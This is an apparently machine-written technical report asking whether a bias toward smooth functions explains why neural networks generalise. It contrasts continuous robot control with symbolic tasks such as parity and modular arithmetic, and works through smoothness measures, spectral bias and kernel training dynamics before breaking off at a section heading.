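# Does smoothness explain why neural networks generalise? Continuous control and symbolic tasks compared

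## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples to turn inputs into outputs, such as photographs into labels, sentences into further words, or a robot's joint angles into motor commands. A trained network often gives good outputs for inputs that were not among its examples, and researchers still disagree about why. One common explanation is that networks learn smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs, and that most of the world behaves this way too. This explanation seems well suited to robots and other physical machines, whose positions and forces vary continuously. It seems much less suited to arithmetic, logic and program code, where changing one symbol can change the whole answer.

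### Functions, training and generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the list it receives, applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, so learning means finding a good setting, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

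The usual way to find one is gradient descent. The designer picks a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from the right answers. The algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Gradient descent updates the network's weights many thousands of times. The standard version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which reduces the computation each step needs.

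The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, calls a low loss on the training examples "only an intermediate goal". The final goal is generalisation, which means accuracy on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers estimate it by holding back some examples and testing the trained network on them. In statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of the subject, the generalisation gap is the difference between the share of training examples that a function gets wrong and the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. The theory assumes that fresh examples come from the same source as the training examples. That assumption fails when a robot trained on a laboratory floor walks onto gravel, or when a network trained on five-digit sums is given a fifty-digit one.

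### Why good generalisation is a puzzle

The classical theory attributes a small gap between training and test error to a lack of flexibility. If a method can choose only from a limited range of functions, a good fit to many examples is unlikely to be luck. The central theorem, in Sterkenburg and colleagues' account, is that the theory can guarantee a small gap, given enough data, exactly when the capacity of the class of functions is finite. Capacity measures how freely the class can fit arbitrary labels, and the guarantee weakens as capacity grows. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so by this standard they look much too flexible for a good fit to be trusted.

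Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how flexible neural networks are in practice in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and gave every training image a random label, so that the labels had no connection to the images. They trained standard image networks on this data with unchanged settings. An Inception image classifier with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, and with the usual measures against overfitting switched off, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on the test images.

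The result also held on ImageNet, a far larger collection, where a network matched 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes. Networks also fitted images of pure random noise. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled just some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share scrambled. The networks picked up what signal remained and memorised the rest.

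Neither the quality of the fit nor the number of weights can therefore explain good generalisation. A plainer, fully connected network with slightly more weights than Inception also fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.39% on the test images. Techniques for preventing overfitting explain little of the performance either, since two of them together raised Inception's score only from 85.75% to 89.05%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the experiment that bounds derived from the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that networks cannot generalise. A useful account must also consider something else, such as the geometry of the data or the biases of the training algorithm.

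### Inductive bias, and why none suits every task

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples but differ elsewhere, and training returns only one of them. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, give the simplest example. Zhang and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent on these models always finds a solution with small weights, although the loss contains no term that rewards small weights.

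A construction in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) shows how little the training data settle by themselves. Take a network F(w, z), with weights w and input z, and pick an unseen input z\*. Now define a second network by adding a bump:

G(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z)φ(w)

Here ψ is zero and flat at every training input but not zero at z\*, and φ has a different value at the end of training than at the start. F and G have the same outputs and gradients on the training inputs, so gradient descent moves their weights along the same path, with the same loss at every step. But their predictions at z\* change by different amounts. We cannot tell them apart by watching them train, so to predict behaviour at z\* we have to assume something that rules out bumps like ψ. Assuming that the function has no breaks or corners is not enough, because both functions are infinitely differentiable.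 The assumption has to limit how sharply the function can change.

No such assumption is right everywhere. A method that copies the answer of the nearest known case can predict the temperature at 3:05 fairly well from the temperature at 3:00. But if the same method is used to classify numbers as even or odd, it will label 305 even because 304 is even. Even and odd numbers alternate, so copying the answer from one number to the next is always wrong. More generally, the "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory show that for any learning algorithm, there is some source of data on which it will probably do badly.

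An explanation of generalisation by inductive bias must therefore describe the bias and give a reason why it suits the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that recent accounts tend to supply only the description. Researchers find that training prefers functions with small weights, smooth functions, or functions with short descriptions, call this a preference for simplicity, and rely on simplicity's good reputation to complete the explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation in the way that the classical theorem links capacity to a small generalisation gap. In place of such a theorem, these accounts use an assumption about the world, the data, or one particular field of application.

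### Three kinds of task

Continuous control means repeatedly choosing real-valued actions, such as motor torques, based on real-valued measurements. A walking robot is the standard example. Its sensors measure joint angles, speeds and body tilt, and its controller sets the motor torques many times a second. Each torque changes what the sensors measure next. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026), a network with a built-in smoothness constraint predicts how a legged robot will move. A planner uses those predictions to choose the next movements and keeps revising its plan as the robot moves.

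The inputs and outputs of a symbolic task are discrete symbols, and its answers follow exact rules. In modular addition, for instance, numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. An answer of 3 is just as wrong as an answer of 8. Researchers often use sets of small tasks like this one. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports results on nine, including modular arithmetic, reversing a string, and parity, which is the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones.

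An open-ended task has no fixed list of possible inputs, steps or answers. For example, many different programs could tidy a folder of holiday photographs. A request for one leaves open what to do with duplicates or undated pictures, and whoever writes the program has to decide which steps the job needs. Open-ended tasks usually include symbolic ones. In this example, a single misplaced bracket can stop the program from running.

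### The argument in four premises

In this report, a smooth function is one whose output changes little when its input changes little. Smoothness has several exact measures, and the choice among them matters later. The smoothness explanation consists of four claims.

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, training favours smooth ones.
2. The functions that control needs are smooth.
3. A smooth fit to a smooth target is accurate near the training data, and this suffices for good behaviour.
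4. The targets of symbolic tasks are not smooth, so there the explanation cannot hold.

Premise 1 describes a bias. Mikhail Belkin, a mathematician of machine learning, gives a well-known version in *Fit without fear* (2021). His guiding principle is to "select the smoothest function", by some suitable notion of smoothness, from among those that fit the data perfectly. The principle does not specify which notion is suitable. Premise 2 explains why the bias should suit the task. It requires only that the targets of control be smooth, which is a much weaker claim than that the world as a whole is simple.

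The accuracy stated in premise 3 follows from a short calculation. Suppose the target and the learned function both change by at most K units of output per unit of input, and they agree at some training point. At a distance d from that point, each output can have changed by at most Kd, so the two differ by at most 2Kd. This bound is useful if K is small and training points are never far away. But it applies to a single output, and a robot acts thousands of times in a row. The words "suffices for good behaviour" add a separate claim, that small errors at each moment add up to an acceptable walk.

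Premise 4 limits what smoothness can explain. If it is true, a network may still perform modular addition without mistakes, but something other than smoothness must explain its success.

### Rosca and colleagues on smoothness as a useful bias

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) make the fullest general case for smoothness in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. They argue that keeping a model's output from changing much when its input changes slightly helps with generalisation, resistance to inputs that an attacker has subtly altered, and learning from reward. Part of their evidence is that three older techniques, which engineers adopted because they improve test accuracy, also make the learned function smoother. Weight decay discourages large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping ends training before the fit becomes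 too close.

Rosca and colleagues also try to explain "double descent", the observation that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as networks grow. They suggest that the rise occurs when a network is just large enough to fit the data but can do so only with a jagged function, and that a larger network can fit the data with a smooth one. They present this as a postulate and ask for experiments to test it.

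Their argument about control is more direct. Many control systems learn using a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Torque varies continuously, so a robot almost never repeats an action exactly, and the critic has to estimate the value of untried actions from the nearest ones the robot has tried. A smooth critic does this naturally, and its estimates will usually be right if similar actions earn similar rewards. Here, engineers impose the bias towards smoothness on purpose. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that ordinary training produces this bias by itself.

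The same paper also describes the dangers of imposing smoothness. A constant function is perfectly smooth but useless. In one demonstration, a network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. It fitted them poorly under a strict limit on its steepness, but recovered when Rosca and colleagues raised the limit tenfold or rescaled the data. The right amount of smoothness therefore depends on the units of measurement. It also depends on how distance is defined, and the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) raises a further doubt. Smoothness constraints improved performance in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, but changes to the optimisation method could produce the same gain. Some of the gain may therefore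 come from easier training rather than from a smoother function.

### Chollet on interpolation and program search

François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library and created the ARC-AGI puzzles for measuring machine intelligence, has defended nearly the whole argument since 2017. An early Keras Blog post, *The future of deep learning*, contrasted pattern recognition, which achieves only "local generalization", with abstraction and reasoning. His most recent full statement is in Watson and Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition* (2025).

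The publisher Manning summarises the positive half of Chollet's view in its overview of the chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning*. On this view, deep networks can fit almost anything, but they generalise because real data lie close to a manifold, a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. Photographs of faces, for example, occupy a tiny, orderly part of the space of all pixel patterns. Gradient descent learns smooth mappings that follow the surface well enough to fill in between known points, which Chollet calls interpolation. Smoothness alone is not enough for interpolation, since the data must also have low-dimensional structure and cover the surface densely.

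The negative half of the argument concerns discrete problems. *Deep Learning with Python* describes a network as a chain of continuous geometric transformations, which suits perception well but is a very poor fit for step-by-step logic such as carrying digits in a sum. Chollet's example is sorting. A network can learn from many examples to sort lists of five numbers, with occasional mistakes, but needs retraining for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of Python sort lists of any length. For recognising handwritten digits, a fitted network does better than thousands of lines of hand-coded rules. Chollet attributes the difference to two kinds of abstraction. Value-centric abstraction compares things by distance and averages them into prototypes, while program-centric abstraction looks for exactly matching structure.

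For discrete problems he proposes program synthesis, which searches through possible programs until one reproduces the given examples. The number of candidates explodes as programs get longer, so he wants neural networks to guide the search. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) also recommends this combination. However, he concedes that a continuous function can embed discrete programs, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. He also sees real signs of "fluid intelligence" in OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He credits that advance to adaptation at test time rather than to larger fitted curves, and recent scores on reasoning benchmarks bear on whether he is right.

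Chollet's position is stronger than premise 4. He holds that networks trained in the ordinary way mostly fail to learn exact programs, not just that smoothness would leave their success unexplained. Others doubt that the two methods are so different. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* uses Solomonoff induction as its reference point. This is an ideal learner that considers all possible programs and prefers short ones, and several of the researchers whom Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss think neural networks have a similar preference. A preference for short programs can differ from a preference for smooth functions. For example, a program of a line or two can compute parity, but flipping any single bit of the input reverses the answer.

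## What it means for a learned function to be smooth

A function without breaks or corners can still change very sharply. The function sin(1,000,000x), for example, has derivatives of every order, yet it runs through a full cycle every time x moves by about six millionths. Rosca and colleagues reject differentiability as an inductive bias partly for this reason: it is a very local property. Premise 1 needs a measure of how much the output changes as the input moves. Researchers use several, and they can disagree sharply about the same function. Take a sine wave with a small, fast ripple added:

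g(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function's graph looks like a sine wave with a slightly fuzzy line, because the ripple is only a hundredth as high as the main wave.

### Steepness and curvature

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over the whole domain. In symbols, it is the smallest number K for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

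where the double bars stand for distance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the mathematics. If a differentiable function has one output and its domain has no holes or dents, K is simply the size of its steepest gradient. The slope of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), which never exceeds k and equals k at x = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is k. The slope of g is cos(x) + 10 cos(1000x), so g has a Lipschitz constant of 11, against 1 for the plain sine wave. A ripple that we can barely see makes the function eleven times as steep.

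The Lipschitz constant depends only on where a function is steepest, even if no real input falls there. Limiting the constant therefore restricts the function even in regions that contain no data. In Rosca and colleagues' experiment with the two crescents, the network that failed had a limit of 1 over the whole input space. A penalty on steep gradients near the training points did not cause the same damage. The constant also does not reflect how often a function changes direction. For example, sin(kx)/k has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every k, however fast it oscillates.

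K also depends on how we measure distance. For a function that adds up 100 inputs, K is 10 if we use ordinary straight-line distance, 100 if distance means the largest change in any one input, and 1 if it means the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

For a large network, the exact constant is hard to compute. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, which gives an upper bound because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each therefore give an upper bound of 1,024. But successive layers may not stretch their inputs most in the same direction, and *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* states that such bounds may substantially overestimate the true value.

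The second derivative measures curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Two common summaries are the integral of f″(x)² over the domain and the largest value of |f″(x)|, which is k² for sin(kx). By the second measure, g scores about 10,000 and the plain sine wave scores 1. A straight line with a slope of a thousand scores zero, because curvature does not measure steepness. Curvature also needs adapting for the many networks whose units replace negative values with zero. These networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at creases. The second derivative is zero on each piece and undefined at the creases, so one adds up the changes of slope at the creases instead.

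The choice of smoothness measure changes which function Belkin's principle selects, and therefore what that function predicts between data points. Of all the curves through a few data points, the one with the smallest integral of f′(x)² joins them with straight segments. The one with the smallest integral of f″(x)² is a cubic spline, which bends gradually and can rise above the highest data point.

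### Frequency and total variation

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves, each with a frequency ω and an amplitude f̂(ω). The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so we can ask what share of the total lies above some cutoff frequency Ω:

high-frequency share = (sum of |f̂(ω)|² over |ω| > Ω) / (sum of |f̂(ω)|² over all ω)

With a cutoff of 100, the share for g is about 0.01%. By this measure g is almost as smooth as the plain sine wave, although it is eleven times as steep. The two measures give different results because taking a derivative multiplies the amplitude of each wave by its frequency. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) uses Fourier analysis to bound the Lipschitz constant by the sum of |ω| × |f̂(ω)| over all the waves, which for g is 1 × 1 + 1000 × 0.01 = 11.

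Energy shares can also hide sudden jumps. A square wave, which switches back and forth between −1 and 1, is infinitely steep at every switch, but 81% of its energy lies in its slowest wave. Energy shares also don't show where in the domain the rapid changes happen.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found Fourier measures delicate to implement for trained networks and used total variation instead. They draw two training inputs at random, move in a straight line from one to the other, and add up every rise and fall of the output on the way:

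TV(f) = average over pairs (x₁, x₂) of ∫ |f′(x)| dx along the line from x₁ to x₂

In practice, they estimate total variation by evaluating the network at regularly spaced points on the line and summing the absolute differences between neighbours. The result correlated closely with a Fourier-based measure. Over one cycle of the sine wave, from 0 to 2π, the total variation of sin(x) is 4 and that of g is about 40. But the estimate can miss the ripple entirely if the sample points are too far apart. Total variation also cannot distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one, since a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 either way.

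The lines keep the measurement fairly close to real data, although the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a polynomial to the network's output along each line and compute an "effective degree", which is larger when the fit relies more on high-degree terms. Across image classifiers trained with different settings, a higher effective degree went with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Staying close to real data made a small difference, since the link became slightly weaker when they drew the lines between random noise images instead of real ones.

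### Smoothness in the inputs and in the weights

Researchers also use "smooth" and "flat" in a different sense, to describe a loss that rises slowly as the weights move away from the solution training found, with the data held fixed. A solution is "sharp" if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot.

A network with two weights shows how the sharpness of the loss in the weights differs from the smoothness of the function in its inputs. Let f(x) = a × b × x, and let the only training example be x = 1 with the answer 1, so that the loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.1, b = 10 both give f(x) = x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the sharpness of the loss with respect to a, measured by the second derivative 2b², is 2 at the first setting and 200 at the second.

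Zhang, Li and colleagues object to sharpness because it depends on how the weights represent a function, and their measurements support the objection. In one group of image models, trained partly on blended pairs of images, the sharper models had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, the opposite of what advocates of flatness would expect. A flat loss is therefore no evidence for premise 1, which concerns changes in the input.

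### Sensitivity and degree for strings of bits

A function of a bit string has no ordinary derivative, because the smallest possible change to its input is flipping one bit. The function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) explains that this mean equals the sum of the bits' influences, where a bit's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the output at a random input.

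On strings of 11 bits, a function that copies the first bit changes only when that bit does, so its average sensitivity is 1. Parity changes with every flip, so its average sensitivity is 11, the maximum. Majority outputs whichever value is more common. A single flip changes the majority only if the bits split six to five, as they do in 924 of the 2,048 possible strings, and the flipped bit is one of the six. Its average sensitivity is therefore 924 × 6 / 2,048, or about 2.71. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a formula for the influence of one voter in an election that leads to the same number. The formula also implies that majority's average sensitivity grows only with the square root of the number of bits. On 101 bits it is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

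A function can have low average sensitivity and still be very sensitive at particular inputs. The function that outputs 1 only if all 11 bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of about 0.01, because it is almost always 0, but when all the bits are 1, flipping any one of them changes the output. Average sensitivity also covers only single flips. Noise sensitivity accounts for several flips at once by measuring the probability that the output changes when each bit flips independently with some small probability. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, copying has a noise sensitivity of 10% and parity on 11 bits has one of about 46%, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

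The other common measure for bits is polynomial degree. If we write the two values of a bit as 1 and −1, O'Donnell shows, every function of the bits equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared. Copying is x₁, with degree 1. Parity is the product x₁x₂…x₁₁, with degree 11. The majority of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

These products do the work of waves in Fourier analysis. A product of many bits changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so it resembles a wave of high frequency. For functions with outputs 1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) uses an exact link between the two measures:

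average sensitivity = sum over all terms of (degree of the term) × (its coefficient)²

For the majority of three bits this gives ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5.

Degree is a coarse measure because it ignores the size of the highest term. Majority on 11 bits has degree 11, like parity, but its top term accounts for only about 6% of the sum of squared coefficients. Still, a function with high degree cannot have very low sensitivity at every input. Huang (2019) proved a theorem in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* which implies that the sensitivity at some input is at least the square root of the degree.

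### Program length

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, measures a different kind of simplicity. For a function of 11 bits, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the function's 2,048 outputs in order. A program of one or two lines is enough for parity. But there are 2 to the power of 2,048 functions on 11 bits and far fewer short programs, so a typical function needs a program about as long as its list of outputs.

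| Function of 11 bits | Average sensitivity | Degree | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | A line or two |
| Majority | 2.71 | 11 | A line or two |
| Typical random function | About 5.5 | Usually 11 | About 2,048 bits |
| Parity | 11 | 11 | A line or two |

Parity is twice as sensitive as a function whose outputs are set by coin tosses, yet a very short program can compute it. It is just as easy to construct a smooth function that needs a long program. Suppose a thousand posts stand in a row, 100 metres apart, and each has a random height between zero and one metre, chosen from 1,024 possible values. A curve can pass through the tops without ever being steeper than two centimetres per metre, so it is very smooth. But each height takes 10 bits to specify, so a program that reproduces the curve needs about 10,000 bits.

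No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tries several. The usual one is the compressed size of the list of outputs. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) gives 010101… as an example of a string that compresses well although it changes at every step. But a standard compressor finds no pattern in the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

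Teney and colleagues list frequency, compressibility and sensitivity together as approximations to Kolmogorov complexity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) offers some support, citing work on language-processing networks in which sensitivity correlated well with other complexity measures. One would expect a correlation, because a function whose output rarely changes produces long runs of equal values, which compress well. But the correlation holds only in general and fails badly for parity, which *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes as a canonical hard case for gradient-based learning. Evidence that networks are biased towards "simple" functions may therefore support premise 1 or a bias towards short programs, depending on how the experimenters measured simplicity.

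### Distances between symbols

A function's sensitivity depends on how we write its input. Even and odd numbers alternate on the number line, but in binary the last digit alone tells them apart, so the average sensitivity is 1. We can also reduce the sensitivity of an 11-bit string's parity from 11 to 1 if we replace the first bit with the parity of the whole string and leave the other ten alone. The original string's parity is then just the new first bit. No information is lost, because the original first bit equals the parity of the new string. But this means that the function that returns the original first bit now has a sensitivity of 11 instead of 1.

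There is always a smooth function that fits a finite set of discrete data, so fitting one does not avoid the problem. If no two inputs are closer than δ, we can place a smooth bump of radius less than δ/2 around each input, with its peak at the required output, and set the function to zero elsewhere. The bumps do not overlap, so the function has derivatives of every order and is correct at every input. This works for both parity and a random table of outputs.

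Limiting the steepness does not help much either. If the outputs span a range R and the points are at least δ apart, there is always a function through them with a Lipschitz constant of at most R/δ. If the strings of bits are the corners of a cube with sides of length 1, and the outputs are 0 and 1, every function of the bits extends to one with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and only constant functions can have a smaller one. Copying a bit and computing parity therefore have the same minimum constant. If the sides are ten times as long, both constants fall to 0.1.

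Whether a function is continuous depends on how the distance between states is defined. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) prove this for two extreme cases in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*. If every pair of different states is at distance 1, every function of the state is continuous, but if all states are at distance 0 from one another, only constant functions are.

Language models turn each symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which they learn during training. Embeddings supply the distances that the symbols lack. Zhang, Li and colleagues had to use them to measure text models, because there is no point halfway between two words. A good embedding can make an awkward rule smoother, as when a network places the numbers of modular arithmetic around a circle. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about a task in a particular encoding. A defender of the smoothness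 explanation can answer it with an encoding in which the target is smooth, but would then have to explain why training finds that encoding.

### Continuous policies with discrete actions

In control, the measurements are continuous but the available actions may be discrete. For example, a robot approaching a post might have two actions, "pass on the left" and "pass on the right". A policy is the function from what an agent observes to what it does, and a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. A state space is connected if it is all in one piece, as the robot's possible positions on an open floor are. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy is continuous, the actions are discrete and the state space is connected, the policy must choose the same action everywhere.

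The proof sets the distance between any two different actions to 1. Continuity means that for any tolerance, all states close enough to a given state have actions within that tolerance of its action. With a tolerance of ½, these nearby states must all have exactly the same action as the given state, because no two different actions are that close. If the policy used both actions, the "left" states and the "right" states would therefore divide the floor into two separate pieces, neither containing any of its boundary points. A connected space cannot be divided this way, so one of the two sets must be empty.

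A deterministic policy that sometimes goes left and sometimes right must therefore jump somewhere, however smooth the underlying network is. The theorem does not apply to a network that outputs probabilities, since these can change gradually. The robot might go right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where x is its distance to the right of the post's centre line. This sigmoid curve has a Lipschitz constant of k/4. Luo and colleagues confirm the factor of ¼ and correct earlier papers that gave 1. They also find a constant of ½ for softmax, the function that turns scores for several options into probabilities. If the probability of going right is to rise from 10% to 90% within one centimetre, k must be about 440 per metre, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about 110 per metre. The policy is continuous but steep, and near the centre line the robot chooses almost at random.

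If the robot always takes the most probable action, the policy is deterministic again and the jump returns where the probabilities are equal. The same happens when a language model always outputs its most probable next word. The theorem also does not apply when the actions are continuous. A steering angle can take every value between left and right, but in this example the middle values would steer the robot into the post.

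## Why neural networks tend to learn smooth functions

Premise 1 is that training favours smooth functions among those that fit the data. The best-documented tendency of this kind is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying parts. Rahaman and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They tracked the Fourier coefficients of networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and found that during training the coefficients matched the target's in order from the lowest frequency to the highest. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), this order did not depend on the amplitudes of the frequency components. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that a second group reached similar conclusions at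 about the same time by comparing the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the training error.

Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns, so it doesn't by itself establish premise 1, which is about the function the network has at the end of training. A network might fit the slow waves first and still finish with a jagged function. The mathematics of very wide networks connects the two claims.

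### How the training error shrinks

Suppose a network has n training inputs, and let eᵢ be its error on input i, the output minus the target. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If gradient descent takes very small steps, we can treat training time t as continuous. The chain rule then tells us how the errors change:

rate of change of eᵢ = −(Kᵢ₁e₁ + Kᵢ₂e₂ + … + Kᵢₙeₙ)

To find Kᵢⱼ, we list how strongly each weight affects the output at input i, make the same list for input j, and take the dot product of the two lists. Kᵢⱼ is large if the weight changes that raise one output also raise the other. Researchers call the table of all these values, K, the neural tangent kernel. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that equations of this form hold exactly even when K changes during training. In a very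 wide network that stays near its initial weights, K hardly changes, so we can treat it as constant.

The error then splits into modes, which are patterns of errors across the training inputs that keep their shape as they shrink. In mathematical terms they are the eigenvectors of K, and each has an eigenvalue λᵢ that sets its speed:

size of mode i at time t = initial size × exp(−λᵢt)

At t = 5, a mode with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its initial error left, while a mode with λ = 0.01 still has 95%.

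Two training inputs that lie close together can produce both of these eigenvalues. Let K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 0.505 and K₁₂ = K₂₁ = 0.495, which means the two outputs depend on the weights in nearly the same way. Equal errors shrink at a rate of 0.505 + 0.495 = 1, while errors of equal size but opposite sign shrink at a rate of 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. Suppose the targets are 3 and 1 and both outputs start at 0. At t = 5 the outputs are about 2.04 and 1.94, so the network has learned the average of the targets but almost nothing about their difference. The outputs don't reach 2.99 and 1.01 until t = 500.

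The same thing happens with many inputs. A weight change that raises the output at one input usually raises it at neighbouring inputs too. If neighbouring errors have the same sign, their effects on the weights add up, but if the signs alternate, the effects nearly cancel. The kernel's smooth modes therefore have large eigenvalues and its rough modes have small ones. This depends on the network's design, and *Spectral methods* says the evidence for such a kernel covers only some architectures.

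Given enough time, the error along every mode with a positive eigenvalue disappears, so differences in learning speed alone do not select a smooth function. But the eigenvalue λ also limits how little the weights can move, because changing the outputs by one unit along a mode requires a distance of at least 1/√λ, which is 1 for λ = 1 and 10 for λ = 0.01. A very wide network near its initial weights behaves like a linear model, and gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect fit that requires the least movement. Rapid variation requires a lot of movement, so the trained network varies rapidly only where fitting the data requires it. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares the effect to an explicit penalty on high frequencies. Stopping training early adds to the effect, because the network has not yet learned the rough modes.

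The frequencies that matter are those of the function over the input space, which can differ from its frequencies along the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a wavy line with coordinates (s, sin(100s)) and the target is sin(100s). The target oscillates rapidly along the line, but it is a linear function of the inputs because it equals the second coordinate. Rahaman and colleagues point out more generally that a smooth function of the inputs can vary rapidly over data with a complicated shape.

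In practical networks, the kernel K changes during training. Litman and Guo, in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, tracked it through a training run. The difference between K and the starting kernel peaked at 4.8 times the starting kernel's size and settled at 2.4 times. The modes and their eigenvalues therefore shift too, so the exponential formula with fixed λ no longer applies.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose a reason why the bias could persist through these shifts. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy, and the noise favours functions that many different weight settings can produce. A ReLU network can bend only at its creases, so a rough change to its function requires much more rearrangement of the creases than a smooth one. From this they derive that noise tends to align the large eigenvalues of the kernel with smooth directions. The effect grows with the noise and disappears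 without it. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which they acknowledge is not true of ordinary small-batch noise.

### Small weights and few bends

For simple ReLU networks with one input and a single hidden layer of unlimited width, we can calculate the preference exactly, without following the training. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked how small the weights of such a network can be if it is to compute a given function f. They measured the size of the weights as half the sum of their squares, leaving out the constants that shift each unit.

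A hidden unit adds a term a × max(0, w(x − b)) to the output. This term is flat on one side of b and has a slope of aw on the other, so the unit creates one crease, where the slope changes by |aw|. Its two weights cost ½(a² + w²), which is never less than |aw| and equals it when a and w are the same size. For example, a crease that changes the slope by 4 costs 4 if a = w = 2, but 8.5 if a = 4 and w = 1. The cheapest network therefore pays one unit for each unit of change in slope. Savarese and colleagues prove that the minimum cost of f is

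max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope, including the sudden changes at creases. The second term accounts for overall tilt, so the formula gives 2 for the line f(x) = x even though it has no bends. The formula also implies that a function's steepness never exceeds the number the formula gives for it, so keeping the weights small limits the Lipschitz constant.

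The network can fit a set of data points with the smallest overall weight size by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Other fits may also reach this minimum, because a gradual change in slope needs no larger weights overall than a sudden change of the same total size. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a very small penalty on the weights. Both networks reached the minimum overall weight size of 4.35, but they computed different functions.

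Favouring small weights does not prevent a network from fitting a jagged target, but the fit requires larger weights. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the targets rise steadily from 0 to 1, the lowest possible weight penalty is 0.01. If the targets are 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, the slope reverses at each of the 99 interior points, and the lowest penalty is 198. The network can still fit all the data, but the lowest-penalty fit continues in a straight line beyond 100, so it is wrong at 101.

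These results require the weights to be kept small, for example by weight decay, and they apply only to functions of one input variable. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studies how large the weights must be to represent a function of several variables, where a unit's crease is a line or a plane instead of a point.

### Untrained networks already compute simple functions

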